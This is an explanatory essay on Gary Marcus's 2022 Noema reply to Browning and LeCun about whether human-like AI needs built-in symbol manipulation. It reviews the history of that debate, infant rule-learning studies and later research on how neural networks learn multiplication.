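# Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI"

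## What were Marcus, Browning and LeCun arguing about?

*Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* is a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about what artificial intelligence needs besides neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these units. Marcus holds that deep learning alone is unsuited to some tasks, including reasoning and parts of language, and that human-like AI will have to combine it with symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to discrete symbols, as algebra, logic and ordinary software do.

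Marcus's essay is the third piece in an exchange that began in March 2022, when he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the science magazine Nautilus. The first reply came from Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Their essay, *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, appeared in the magazine Noema on June 16. Marcus replied to them with this essay, which Noema published on August 11.

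The two sides were sometimes discussing different questions. In Nautilus, Marcus argued that AI needs symbol manipulation, against researchers who he thought wanted to get rid of it. Browning and LeCun agreed that AI needs it and asked whether engineers have to build the ability in or whether a network can learn it. The two sides also differed on which systems count as hybrids, meaning systems that use both neural networks and symbol manipulation.

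### How a network learns and how a symbolic program works

Take the task of recognising a chair in a photograph. A network receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by its connection strengths, or weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The result goes to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for each category. Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are worthless.

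LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for Nature, describe what happens next. The programmer defines an error E, which measures how far the network's scores lie from the right ones. For every weight w, the learning algorithm computes the derivative ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. Then it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

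new w = old w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for every layer by working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus. After many rounds, images of chairs end up close together in the network's internal space, and the network can classify a new photograph by how near it falls to that cluster, without anyone having to write down what a chair is.

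The sums (3−2)−1 and 3−(2−1) contain the same numbers in the same order, but the first equals 0 and the second equals 2. A symbolic program gets both right by finding the innermost bracket, replacing the x−y inside it with the difference, and repeating. The x and y are variables, placeholders that the rule treats the same way whatever value fills them. The program therefore doesn't need to have processed similar sums before, which is what Marcus values in symbols. A system that judged sums by resemblance would have trouble with these two because they look almost identical. It would have the advantage with chairs, because recognizing a chair depends mostly on its resemblance to other chairs.

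LeCun and colleagues draw the same contrast in terms of representation. In a logic-based program, all that matters about a symbol is whether it is identical to another. A network represents a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways, such as Tuesday and Wednesday. Much of what the network learns about one word then carries over to the other.

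The two methods are hard to join because of the derivative. It is useful only where a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error, which is why the Nature review requires the parts of a network to be relatively smooth functions. Suppose a program applies one rule if a weight w is below 0.5 and another if it is above, and that at w = 0.3 it applies the wrong one. Nudging w to 0.31 changes nothing, so the derivative is zero and can't be used to tell which way to move w. At 0.5 the output jumps and there is no derivative. Either way, no useful error signal gets back past the choice of rule. This is what Browning and LeCun mean when they call a hard-coded symbol module non-differentiable, and so incompatible with deep learning.

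"Incompatible" overstates it somewhat. LeCun's June 2022 position paper, which the blog New Savanna (2022) quotes at length, illustrates the same problem with a self-driving car. The angle of the wheels varies continuously, so gradients (the full set of derivatives) can guide a search over it, but whether to turn left or right at a fork is a discrete choice. A system can still make such choices by trying every option or, if there are too many, by searching a tree of possible moves. LeCun objects that these methods are less efficient than following a gradient, so he wants networks to learn representations that approximate the discrete problem with a smooth one.

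In the toy example, the program would output a blend, say 70% of one rule's answer and 30% of the other's, with w setting the proportions. Any small change to w would then change the output. Attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, similarly mixes its inputs in learned proportions, where a conventional program would pick one. But a blend is still an approximation, and Browning and LeCun acknowledge that someone solving an equation usually wants the exact answer.

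### The history behind the dispute

In the earliest work on neural networks, in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons that could carry out logic. Neural networks and symbols became rival approaches in the following decade. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI, thought symbol manipulation was the way forward, while Frank Rosenblatt proposed machines that relied mainly on statistics, with neuron-like nodes that added up numerical inputs. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks were severely limited, and interest in them sank for more than a decade.

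Symbolic AI also had problems. Turning an expert's knowledge into rules and facts was slow and expensive, which researchers named the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It was also hard to write rules for vague concepts, or for every pattern in an ambiguous world, though rules for logic were easy enough.

Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks in the 1980s, and researchers began to argue about how people learn the English past tense. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce past-tense forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, it learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training, picked up patterns among irregular verbs such as "send" and "sent", and for a while made childlike errors such as "broked". Many researchers took this to suggest that rule-like behaviour does not require a rule. Steven Pinker and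 Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network did badly on some new regular verbs, which anyone who knew the rule "add -ed" would get right. Marcus wrote a dissertation on children's errors like "broked" and sided with those who thought rules were needed.

The most influential objection came the same year in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They start from what they call the systematicity of thought, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explain this by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind can recombine them. *Systematicity redux*, by the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, sets out the resulting dilemma for neural networks. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, while one that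 explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to symbols, because it only describes the hardware they run on.

Both camps accepted that a network could implement a symbol system. Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves written that network units could be wired up to do everything needed for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The camps disagreed about whether minds, or trained networks, work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "implementational" researchers, who expect to find a symbol processor when they describe the brain's network at a higher level, from "radical" ones, who think symbols were a bad guess about the mind and want to drop them.

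Marcus counted the leaders of deep learning among the radicals, and the Nature review gave him some grounds. At its close, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for new paradigms that would "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". In the same passage they called for systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning, but they wanted the reasoning done with vectors. They were more explicit in their 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, where they listed abilities that symbolic AI had aimed at, such as handling abstract variables, and hoped to design networks that have them while still computing with real-valued vectors. They also wrote that scaling, which means adding data, computation or parameters to much the same method, could not by itself overcome the basic deficiencies of deep learning.

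### The Nautilus essay

Marcus had warned since at least 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, that deep learning might hit a wall. The Nautilus essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus observed that by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists. He argued that deep learning works well when rough results are good enough, as in tagging holiday photos, but badly on cases that differ from its training data. For example, a Tesla in self-driving mode had failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model (a network trained to predict text), was given a story in which someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice, and it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

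Such examples show that the systems of the day were unreliable, but not that larger ones would be, so Marcus needed a separate argument against scaling. He pointed out that the published "scaling laws" tracked how well a model predicts words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. They were also observed regularities, he noted, and might stop holding. He cited research in which bigger models became more fluent but improved less, or not at all, on measures such as truthfulness and common sense. He concluded, more cautiously than his title suggests, that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits".

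To support his own position, Marcus cited the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 contest to build programs that play an old dungeon-exploration game. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. Marcus suspected it won because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so memorised moves are of little use and players have to reason about objects and their relations. His explanation is plausible, but it concerns only one contest.

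He then recommended hybrids, for four reasons. Much human knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and it seemed wasteful to make a machine relearn it. Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic. Symbols were better suited to long chains of reasoning, to the relations between parts and wholes, and to formal verification, which means proving that a system behaves as specified. And engineers could neither explain nor easily fix the mistakes that deep networks made. He added that successful hybrids already existed, such as AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, which combined deep networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s.

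### Browning and LeCun's case

Browning and LeCun made the debate mainly about where a machine's ability to manipulate symbols should come from, a question the Nautilus essay hardly discusses.

Browning and LeCun began with past predictions that neural networks would fail. In the 1960s, networks could not handle non-linear functions; backpropagation solved that in the 1980s. The networks were then hard to train, until simpler and more standardised designs helped in the 1990s. Data and computing power were scarce until 2012, when researchers used graphics cards to train a network on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Critics then complained that deep learning needed too many labels. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, produced GPT-3 without them. Symbolic reasoning was the latest supposed barrier, and Browning and LeCun expected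 networks to overcome it too. This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but it does not show how a network would overcome this barrier.

Browning and LeCun's answer rests on an empiricist view of symbols. They placed Marcus in the nativist tradition in psychology, which holds that people are born with a capacity for symbol manipulation and that language and arithmetic draw on it. The empiricist view is that most thinking, in animals and people alike, consists of simulating what might happen and predicting the best outcome, without symbols. It treats symbols, including words, maps, rituals and social roles, as cultural inventions for coordinating joint activity. On this account, human ancestors gradually learned to use them over about two million years, and the inner monologue is a by-product of these public practices. If people learn to use symbols through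 general learning abilities, a network might do so too, given enough examples of symbols in use. The test would be whether it uses symbols correctly in the world, whatever is going on inside it.

Browning and LeCun therefore claimed that symbolic ability comes in degrees. Their example was DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. It drew an excellent Roman sculpture of a bearded, bespectacled philosopher in a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes produced a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. It did well when all the properties belonged to one object and made mistakes when they were divided among several. If symbolic ability is a matter of degree, these results show a partial skill that may improve. Browning and LeCun attributed to Marcus the view that the ability is all or nothing, in which case the errors prove that the system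 has missed the structure of the sentence. Marcus rejected that description in his reply. Deciding between the two readings would take more than these pictures, because we would need to know whether further training reduces such errors, including on unfamiliar combinations.

They also thought that a built-in module would do harm by forcing all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck, and that it might make deep learning less able to find solutions no programmer would have thought of. This objection is reasonable for a design in which every inference must pass through one hand-written component, but much weaker for a network that uses a calculator or a search procedure only when needed.

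Browning and LeCun's last argument was that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, and the results had often not been "even remotely as good as neural networks". They named no systems and gave no comparisons, which matters because whether the claim holds depends on what counts as a hybrid. Marcus included AlphaGo in his list of successful hybrids, while Browning and LeCun used the term only for models with a non-differentiable symbol manipulator. They also thought it was too soon to tell whether winning at complex games requires hand-crafted knowledge.

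Browning and LeCun still conceded a good deal. They wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They accepted that current models did so unreliably and did not understand people, and that neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor scaling up would be enough for human-like intelligence. They also did not want research on hybrids to stop, writing that "People should go with what works."

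## What does Marcus's essay argue, and do its arguments hold?

Marcus thought these concessions nearly settled the debate in his favor. He reasoned that if everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, then everyone agrees that it must be a hybrid, and the remaining work is to find the right way to build one. He defended this interpretation in the first part of his reply. In the rest, he argued that some of the machinery probably has to be innate, meaning that evolution builds it into an animal, or designers build it into a machine, before learning begins.

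### Learned hybrids

Marcus could make sense of the June essay only by taking it to mean that a system stops being a hybrid if it learns to manipulate symbols. He replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid" and that how a system arises is a separate question from how it operates.

He is right about that, but such a broad definition creates a problem he doesn't discuss. Suppose engineers train an ordinary deep network and find that it does algebra by applying exact rules to symbols. By his definition the network is a hybrid, so he would be right that AI needs hybrids but wrong that deep learning isn't enough, because deep learning alone produced this one. Anyone judging the debate has to decide beforehand which of these claims they are testing.

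Marcus also rejected the narrower definition that Browning and LeCun used. He wrote that symbols do not always rule out gradients, and that people in the field extract rules from trained networks, translate rules into networks and redesign the networks themselves, as well as putting hand-written modules on top of them.

### Did LeCun change his mind?

Marcus called the June essay a "monumental concession". As evidence of the earlier hostility, he cited the 2015 Nature review and a Stanford talk that year in which Hinton likened symbols to one of the great blunders of science. Hinton later compared working on symbols to persisting with petrol engines when electric ones were obviously better. LeCun had dismissed Marcus's 2018 defence of hybrids as "mostly wrong". Even Christopher Manning, a Stanford AI professor whose views are often closer to LeCun's, noticed "some evolution" in LeCun's position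 and asked whether everyone in deep learning had really accepted the need for symbols a decade earlier.

So Browning and LeCun's "everyone agrees" was poor history. It doesn't follow that LeCun had accepted hybrids, and the harshest of these remarks are Hinton's. Marcus also passed over Browning and LeCun's statement that the goal of deep learning is the right symbol-using behaviour in the world and "isn't symbol manipulation inside the machine". They also answered "probably not" to the suggestion that a network's vectors are really discrete symbols. They had accepted that a machine must be able to do algebra, but they could consistently deny that it needs symbolic machinery to do it. LeCun was blunter that September in a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He said he did not know how to add symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks and hoped his own design would achieve the same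 thing "without explicit symbol manipulation".

Marcus had better grounds for complaining that Browning and LeCun misstated his views. They wrote that he thought deep learning "incapable of further progress". In Nautilus he had said only that deep learning might be reaching the limits of scaling, and in 2018 he had called it "one tool among many" and said he saw no need to abandon it. They also wrote that he believed a system that doesn't start with symbol manipulation will never have it. But in *The Algebraic Mind*, his 2001 book on symbols and neural networks, he concluded that his evidence did not "guarantee that the capacities of symbol manipulation are innate".

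Marcus was less convincing in answering the charge that he treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing. He cited MYCIN, a purely symbolic expert system from the 1970s that still did quantitative reasoning. This shows that a symbolic program can reason about matters of degree. But Browning and LeCun were asking whether a system can be partly able to use symbols, and MYCIN has no bearing on that.

### The network that could not copy odd numbers

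Marcus's first argument for innateness also comes from *The Algebraic Mind*, where he showed that three-layer networks, forerunners of today's deeper ones, failed to learn some very simple rules. In his best-known example, from chapter 3 of the book, Marcus (2003) pairs binary numbers with themselves, such as 1010 with 1010, and then asks what goes with 1111. People answer 1111, but 1110 fits the evidence equally well, because all the training numbers were even, which in binary means they ended in 0. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, multilayer perceptrons, the standard layered networks, answer 1110.

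The training rule explains why. Take the simplest network for the job, with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, connected directly to four outputs. The fourth output is

y₄ = f(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)

where b is a constant that training also adjusts, and f turns a large positive sum into nearly 1 and a large negative sum into nearly 0. If the error is half the squared difference between y₄ and its target t₄, then the chain rule gives

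∂E/∂w₄ = (y₄ − t₄) · f′ · x₄

where f′ is the slope of f at that point. In every training example x₄ is 0, so the derivative is 0, and w₄ keeps the small random value it started with. The target is also always 0, so training lowers b and the other weights until the output stays near 0 whatever the first three digits are. Suppose training ends with b = −5, the first three weights at −1, and w₄ still at its initial 0.1. For 1111 the sum is −7.9, which makes the output about 0.0004, and the network answers 1110.

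Adding a hidden layer doesn't change this. The derivative for any weight leading out of the fourth input still contains the factor x₄, and the fourth output still learns to stay off. The first output may copy its digit perfectly, with a weight of 10 from the first input and a constant of −5, but those values belong to its own connections and don't affect the fourth column. Marcus called this training independence.

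Sharing one weight and one constant across all four columns is a small design change that removes the problem. Each output is then f(b + w·x) for its own digit x. The first three columns contain both 0s and 1s in training, which raises w to 10, and the fourth column uses the same weight. Given 1111, the network outputs about 0.99 in every column, even though it never trained on an odd number. Convolutional networks, LeCun's most famous contribution, share weights in the same way across the positions of an image.

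So Marcus was right that the network needs something built in, but here it needs far less than a general symbol system. He could fairly reply that applying one function to every column is already a simple form of algebra.

Later work extended the result. According to *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize* (2016), some learning algorithms cannot apply a rule about identity to new inputs unless they have trained on virtually all possible inputs. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves a related theorem about symmetry. For example, a learner might be trained to accept two-letter words with identical letters, such as AA, and reject others, such as AB, without ever seeing Y or Z. Swapping Y and Z in the second position leaves the training words unchanged but turns YY into YZ. If the swap makes no difference to how the learner works, it must give YY and YZ the same rating,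 so it cannot have learned the rule for those letters.

Whether the swap makes a difference depends on how the network represents letters. If each letter has its own input unit, Y's unit is 0 throughout training, as x₄ was above, and the network fails. If letters share units, as similar words have similar vectors, some of the training carries over, and in the 2021 experiments networks partly succeeded. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) describes how other researchers have since used Marcus's even-and-odd problem as an example of inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some generalisations over others.

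In the Noema essay, Marcus cautiously concluded from his old results that there was "no guarantee" any system would learn these rules, since some networks had failed to. That is true, but it gives little reason to expect a network with a different design to fail.

### What infants can do

The second argument was that babies already show signs of manipulating symbols. It relies mainly on experiments reported in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, Science, 1999). The researchers played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech in three-syllable sentences. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga") and others only ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then played both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long each infant looked towards the sound.

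Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. A second experiment removed a possible clue in the consonants, with the same result. The third compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. Because the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllables usually follow which. Marcus and colleagues inferred that the infants had learned a rule about variables, such as "the first item equals the third". A simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a trace of what came before, failed the same test.

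Other researchers soon offered networks that passed. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) examines about a dozen of these models and finds a weakness in nearly every one. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman, for example, first trained a network to report whether each syllable matched the one before. They then trained it to tell the two patterns apart, and on new syllables it gave scores below 0.01 for ABA and above 0.6 for ABB. Marcus objected that the training signal itself followed a symbolic rule: output 1 if X equals Y, otherwise 0. Seidenberg and Elman replied that a signal from outside doesn't put a rule inside the network. Alhama and Zuidema accept this reply but point out that the infants had no such feedback and heard only one pattern.

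Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus tried a network with no special components, which failed, and then a version that succeeded because it could compare each syllable with the last five. Thomas Shultz's network represented each syllable as a single number and seemed to work, until critics showed that it failed with other syllables and with numbers outside its training range. Overall, the networks did well when researchers gave them a suitable encoding, relevant earlier training or a detector for repetitions. This again suggests that a learner needs the right starting point, but it doesn't show that the starting point is symbolic.

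The infant result that all these models assume now looks doubtful. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants. The average effect was about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original study, and there were signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the original recordings and 96 infants in the Netherlands. The infants looked for an average of 6.52 seconds when the pattern was familiar and 6.60 seconds when it was not, which is no real difference. This paper came out six months before Marcus's Noema essay, which does not mention it.

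A much larger test followed in September 2026. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 650 infants aged five to twelve months from 30 laboratories. They found no sign of rule learning overall, and no effect of age, language background or method on it. Their data were about 30 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. The study was also large enough to detect a modest effect. In the team's simulations, 400 infants were enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation 93% of the time.

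There are still ways to defend the original finding. The Dutch infants were hearing English sounds, and the larger study used new syllables chosen to suit many languages. Only 19 of its infants matched the original study in age, language and method, and they showed no effect either. Looking time is also an indirect measure, and related projects are now trying pupil size and brain imaging. But Visser and colleagues point out that an ability to handle variables should not depend much on which syllables fill them.

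Marcus's second argument is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2022. The empiricist view could still be wrong, because an innate ability might appear only later in childhood, and children do eventually learn grammar. Marcus also cited later research on logical reasoning in infants, as well as bees that can work out the sun's changing direction in lighting conditions they have never experienced. The bees are good evidence that some knowledge is innate, but this knowledge serves one particular function and isn't a general capacity for symbols.

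### How much to build in

Marcus also attacked Browning and LeCun's argument that deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle. He wrote that start-up valuations had kept rising too, until they stopped. His specific reason to expect trouble was distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system trained on and those it is later given. The even-and-odd example is a pure case of this shift.

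His criticism is sound, but some of his own case is also a prediction from a past record. He argued that networks were still failing at operations such as multiplication 20 years after his book. He could explain the failure weight by weight for the small networks of 2001, but for the large models of 2022 he had only examples of failure and a general account of statistical learning.

His last argument was that a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient. For example, a convolutional network reuses its weights across an image, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part. The designers of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave it representations tailored to molecular biology. LeCun's own proposed architecture had six built-in modules, including a hard-wired one that measures the agent's discomfort. Marcus asked why LeCun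 would accept all this but reject symbols. He noted that a baby ibex can climb down a mountainside soon after birth, and asked why a new network shouldn't start with some ability to manipulate symbols.

Neither convolution nor AlphaFold 2's representations amount to general symbol manipulation, so these examples are better evidence for built-in structure than for built-in symbols. Browning and LeCun's objections to a built-in symbol module give engineers a practical reason to build in other structure but leave out symbols, but they are little evidence about what evolution gave humans.

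LeCun also gave a historical reply in the ZDNET interview. Until 2012, computer vision relied on hand-designed features with a small learned component on top. Networks trained end to end then replaced that approach, and much the same happened in speech recognition. But LeCun still wanted some built-in structure, saying that a system needs "the right prior, the right architecture, the right structure". This suggests the two men disagreed about how much structure to build in and what kind.

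### The three classes

Marcus ended by dividing systems into three classes:

- systems with symbol manipulation fully built in, such as nearly all programming languages
- systems that start without it but can learn it, given suitable data and training
- systems that cannot learn all of it even when suitable training is available

The deep learning systems of 2022 seemed to Marcus unable to learn symbol manipulation, because they started without symbolic machinery and had not reliably acquired any. He also cited DeepMind's paper *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* as evidence that a network's architecture largely determines how it generalises.

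The classification is useful because it distinguishes systems that learn symbols from systems that lack them, which the word "hybrid" does not. Marcus's placement of deep learning is harder to justify. A system that has not learned something may be incapable of it, or may not yet have had the right training, and a record of failures is consistent with both. We would need a proof about the architecture, like the one for copying binary digits, or a trial with training that everyone accepts as adequate, to tell which is true. A single clear success would be enough to move a system out of the class.

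In *Cognizant Machines*, Noema's editor, Gardels, summed up the remaining disagreement as one about how symbolic reasoning arises. This is accurate but leaves out the dispute over whether the neural networks of the time could acquire symbolic reasoning at all.

### The quarrel after August 2022

Later in August, Browning and LeCun published another Noema essay, *AI And The Limits Of Language*, arguing that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. In the ZDNET interview the next month, LeCun repeated that scaling was not enough and described how he wanted machines to reason. A machine would have a model that predicts the results of its actions and a cost function that gives better results lower scores. It would start with a rough plan, compute how a small change to each action would alter the score, and keep adjusting the plan until the score was low.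 Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since around 1960. The method uses gradients, as training does, but it changes the plan instead of the network's weights.

In the same interview, LeCun said that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. This was false, and ZDNET added a list of five papers that Marcus supplied. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, paired quotations from the two men to argue that LeCun was repeating him without credit. Both had said that a better ladder won't get you to the moon, Marcus in 2012 and LeCun in 2022. The quotations show that they agreed on what was missing, including common sense and reasoning. But Marcus also wrote that LeCun was now "endorsing symbol-manipulation", although LeCun had just told ZDNET that he hoped to do without it.

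In an October interview with ZDNET, *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022), Marcus said that "in a different world" he and LeCun would be allies, since both thought scaling was not enough. But they still disagreed about innateness. Marcus thought biology showed "a huge mix of innate structure", while LeCun, he said, would like everything to be learned. Relations got worse in November over Galactica, Meta's language model for science. Marcus recalls in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that the two sides traded insults.

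LeCun has since left Meta and become one of the best-known critics of large language models. In a January 2026 interview quoted by New Savanna (2026), he said they were not a path to human-level intelligence and that the whole industry had been "L.L.M.-pilled". By April his new company, AMI Labs, had raised more than $1 billion to pursue world models, which predict the effects of actions, according to Brown University (2026). His alternative still has no explicit symbols. In a dialogue, LeCun (2026) again describes finding the right actions by optimisation, with a trained network predicting their results. He hasn't moved towards nativism either. He sided against Noam Chomsky, who held that humans have an inbuilt capacity for language, in Chomsky's debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought most of it was learned. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes LeCun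 telling the Financial Times how he read the debate as a student.

Marcus continued to dispute LeCun's originality. In November 2025, he complained in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that the press had portrayed LeCun as a lone genius. Two months later, in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he took LeCun's side over the departure from Meta but doubted that LeCun's new company would succeed.

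## Have neural networks learned to manipulate symbols?

Marcus used multiplication to test whether a network had learned a rule. He wrote that Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, still struggled to multiply 4-digit numbers, though he gave no accuracy figure. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reported that Minerva, working without a calculator, solved 33.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with one attempt at each, and 50.3% when its final answer was the most common of 64 attempts. A model that can solve half of these problems but struggles to multiply 4-digit numbers does seem not to have learned the rule for multiplication.

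### Multiplication without a calculator

Long multiplication breaks 4,738 × 2,956 into four partial products:

- 4,738 × 6 = 28,428
- 4,738 × 50 = 236,900
- 4,738 × 900 = 4,264,200
- 4,738 × 2,000 = 9,476,000

They add up to 14,005,528. The calculation takes 16 one-digit multiplications plus the carrying and adding, or about 30 steps in all. If a system gets each step right with probability p and never catches a mistake, its chance of a correct answer is p³⁰, which is about 74% when p is 0.99 and 97% when p is 0.999. Eight-digit numbers need roughly four times as many steps, which lowers those chances to 30% and 89%.

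A wrong answer can therefore come from a system that has learned the rule but sometimes slips, as people do, or from one that never learned it. Longer problems help distinguish them. Slips reduce accuracy gradually as the numbers grow, while a system without the rule should fail abruptly outside its training range.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4, with no special training, got 59% of 3-digit by 3-digit products right. They then trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed abruptly on larger ones. Examples with the steps written out didn't help it with larger sizes, and neither did 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training. They also showed how a network can get part of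 an answer right without multiplying. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digits give a good guess at how the product begins.

The middle digits are harder. In 14,005,528, the thousands digit depends on four one-digit products (4×6, 7×5, 3×9 and 8×2) and on a carry of 13, which depends on six more products. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 4-digit multiplication. It got about 81% of digits right but under 1% of whole products, because it never learned the middle digits. A 12-layer version did no better.

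Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In one, the examples at first included the partial products, and Bai and colleagues deleted a little more of this working after each pass until only the question and answer remained. The same small network then scored 100%. In the other, they also penalized the network for errors in predicting the running total in each column, and it scored 99%. They found that the first layer of the network that scored 100% combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions, and the second layer fetched the results needed for the next digit.

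The original failure was therefore due to training, since the same architecture could do the task. But people who already knew the algorithm had to guide the network towards it, and they trained and tested it only on 4-digit numbers.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, got exact answers at far greater lengths by building in more structure. Wei's network has 321 adjustable parameters. After training on binary numbers of 2 to 6 digits, it multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without an error in the test. However, Wei supplied a grid that already contained the product of every pair of digits, trained the network on single steps of the correct procedure, and rounded its output to whole numbers after each step. Transformers with the same grid and training learned the single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers. This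 supports Marcus's view that a little built-in structure can help a lot, and Wei calls the system neuro-symbolic.

Large language models improved at arithmetic mainly by writing out their working. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that OpenAI's GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit numbers, while its o1 model had trouble only with numbers longer than nine digits. Reasoning models, of which o1 was an early example, are language models trained to write intermediate steps before they answer.

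In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) measured how much the steps matter. They told the models not to use tools and tested them on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 got 97.8% of products exactly right with high reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.2% with a large reasoning budget. The researchers couldn't rule out hidden tool use by the commercial models, so they treat the scores as upper limits. They also found the method inefficient because models produced 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words and numbers) for one calculation.

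Newer models do better still. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave models seven multiplications, five times each, with numbers of up to nine digits. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right. Seven fixed problems are a small sample, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, may well appear in training data. Still, Marcus's 4-digit example no longer distinguishes the best networks from systems that can multiply.

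Multiplication still separates some networks from others. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), four models attempted ten 5-digit multiplications three times each. o1 got all 30 right. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, got 28, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got only four.

Arithmetic in base 7 is a stricter test, because the procedure stays the same but the familiar times table no longer applies. In base 7, 6 × 6 is 51 (five sevens and one). In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, left 6% of 3-digit multiplications in base 7 unsolved after 32 attempts. At four digits it left 74% unsolved, so it does not apply the procedure reliably. Errors that compound across steps could cause a drop this steep, because lowering the chance of success per attempt from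 10% to 1% raises the share of problems unsolved after 32 attempts from about 3% to 72%.

### Longer inputs and new combinations

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study that Marcus cited, went beyond multiplication and tested 20,910 trained networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory they require. Some need only a fixed number of internal states. Reversing a string of any length needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. The researchers classify binary addition as needing a tape that the system can read and write at any point.

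The researchers tested each network on longer sequences than it had trained on. Transformers and simple recurrent networks generalised only on tasks of the lowest rank. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a better memory, could also count. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on higher-ranked tasks. More training data made no difference to some failures, even when the networks fitted the training data perfectly.

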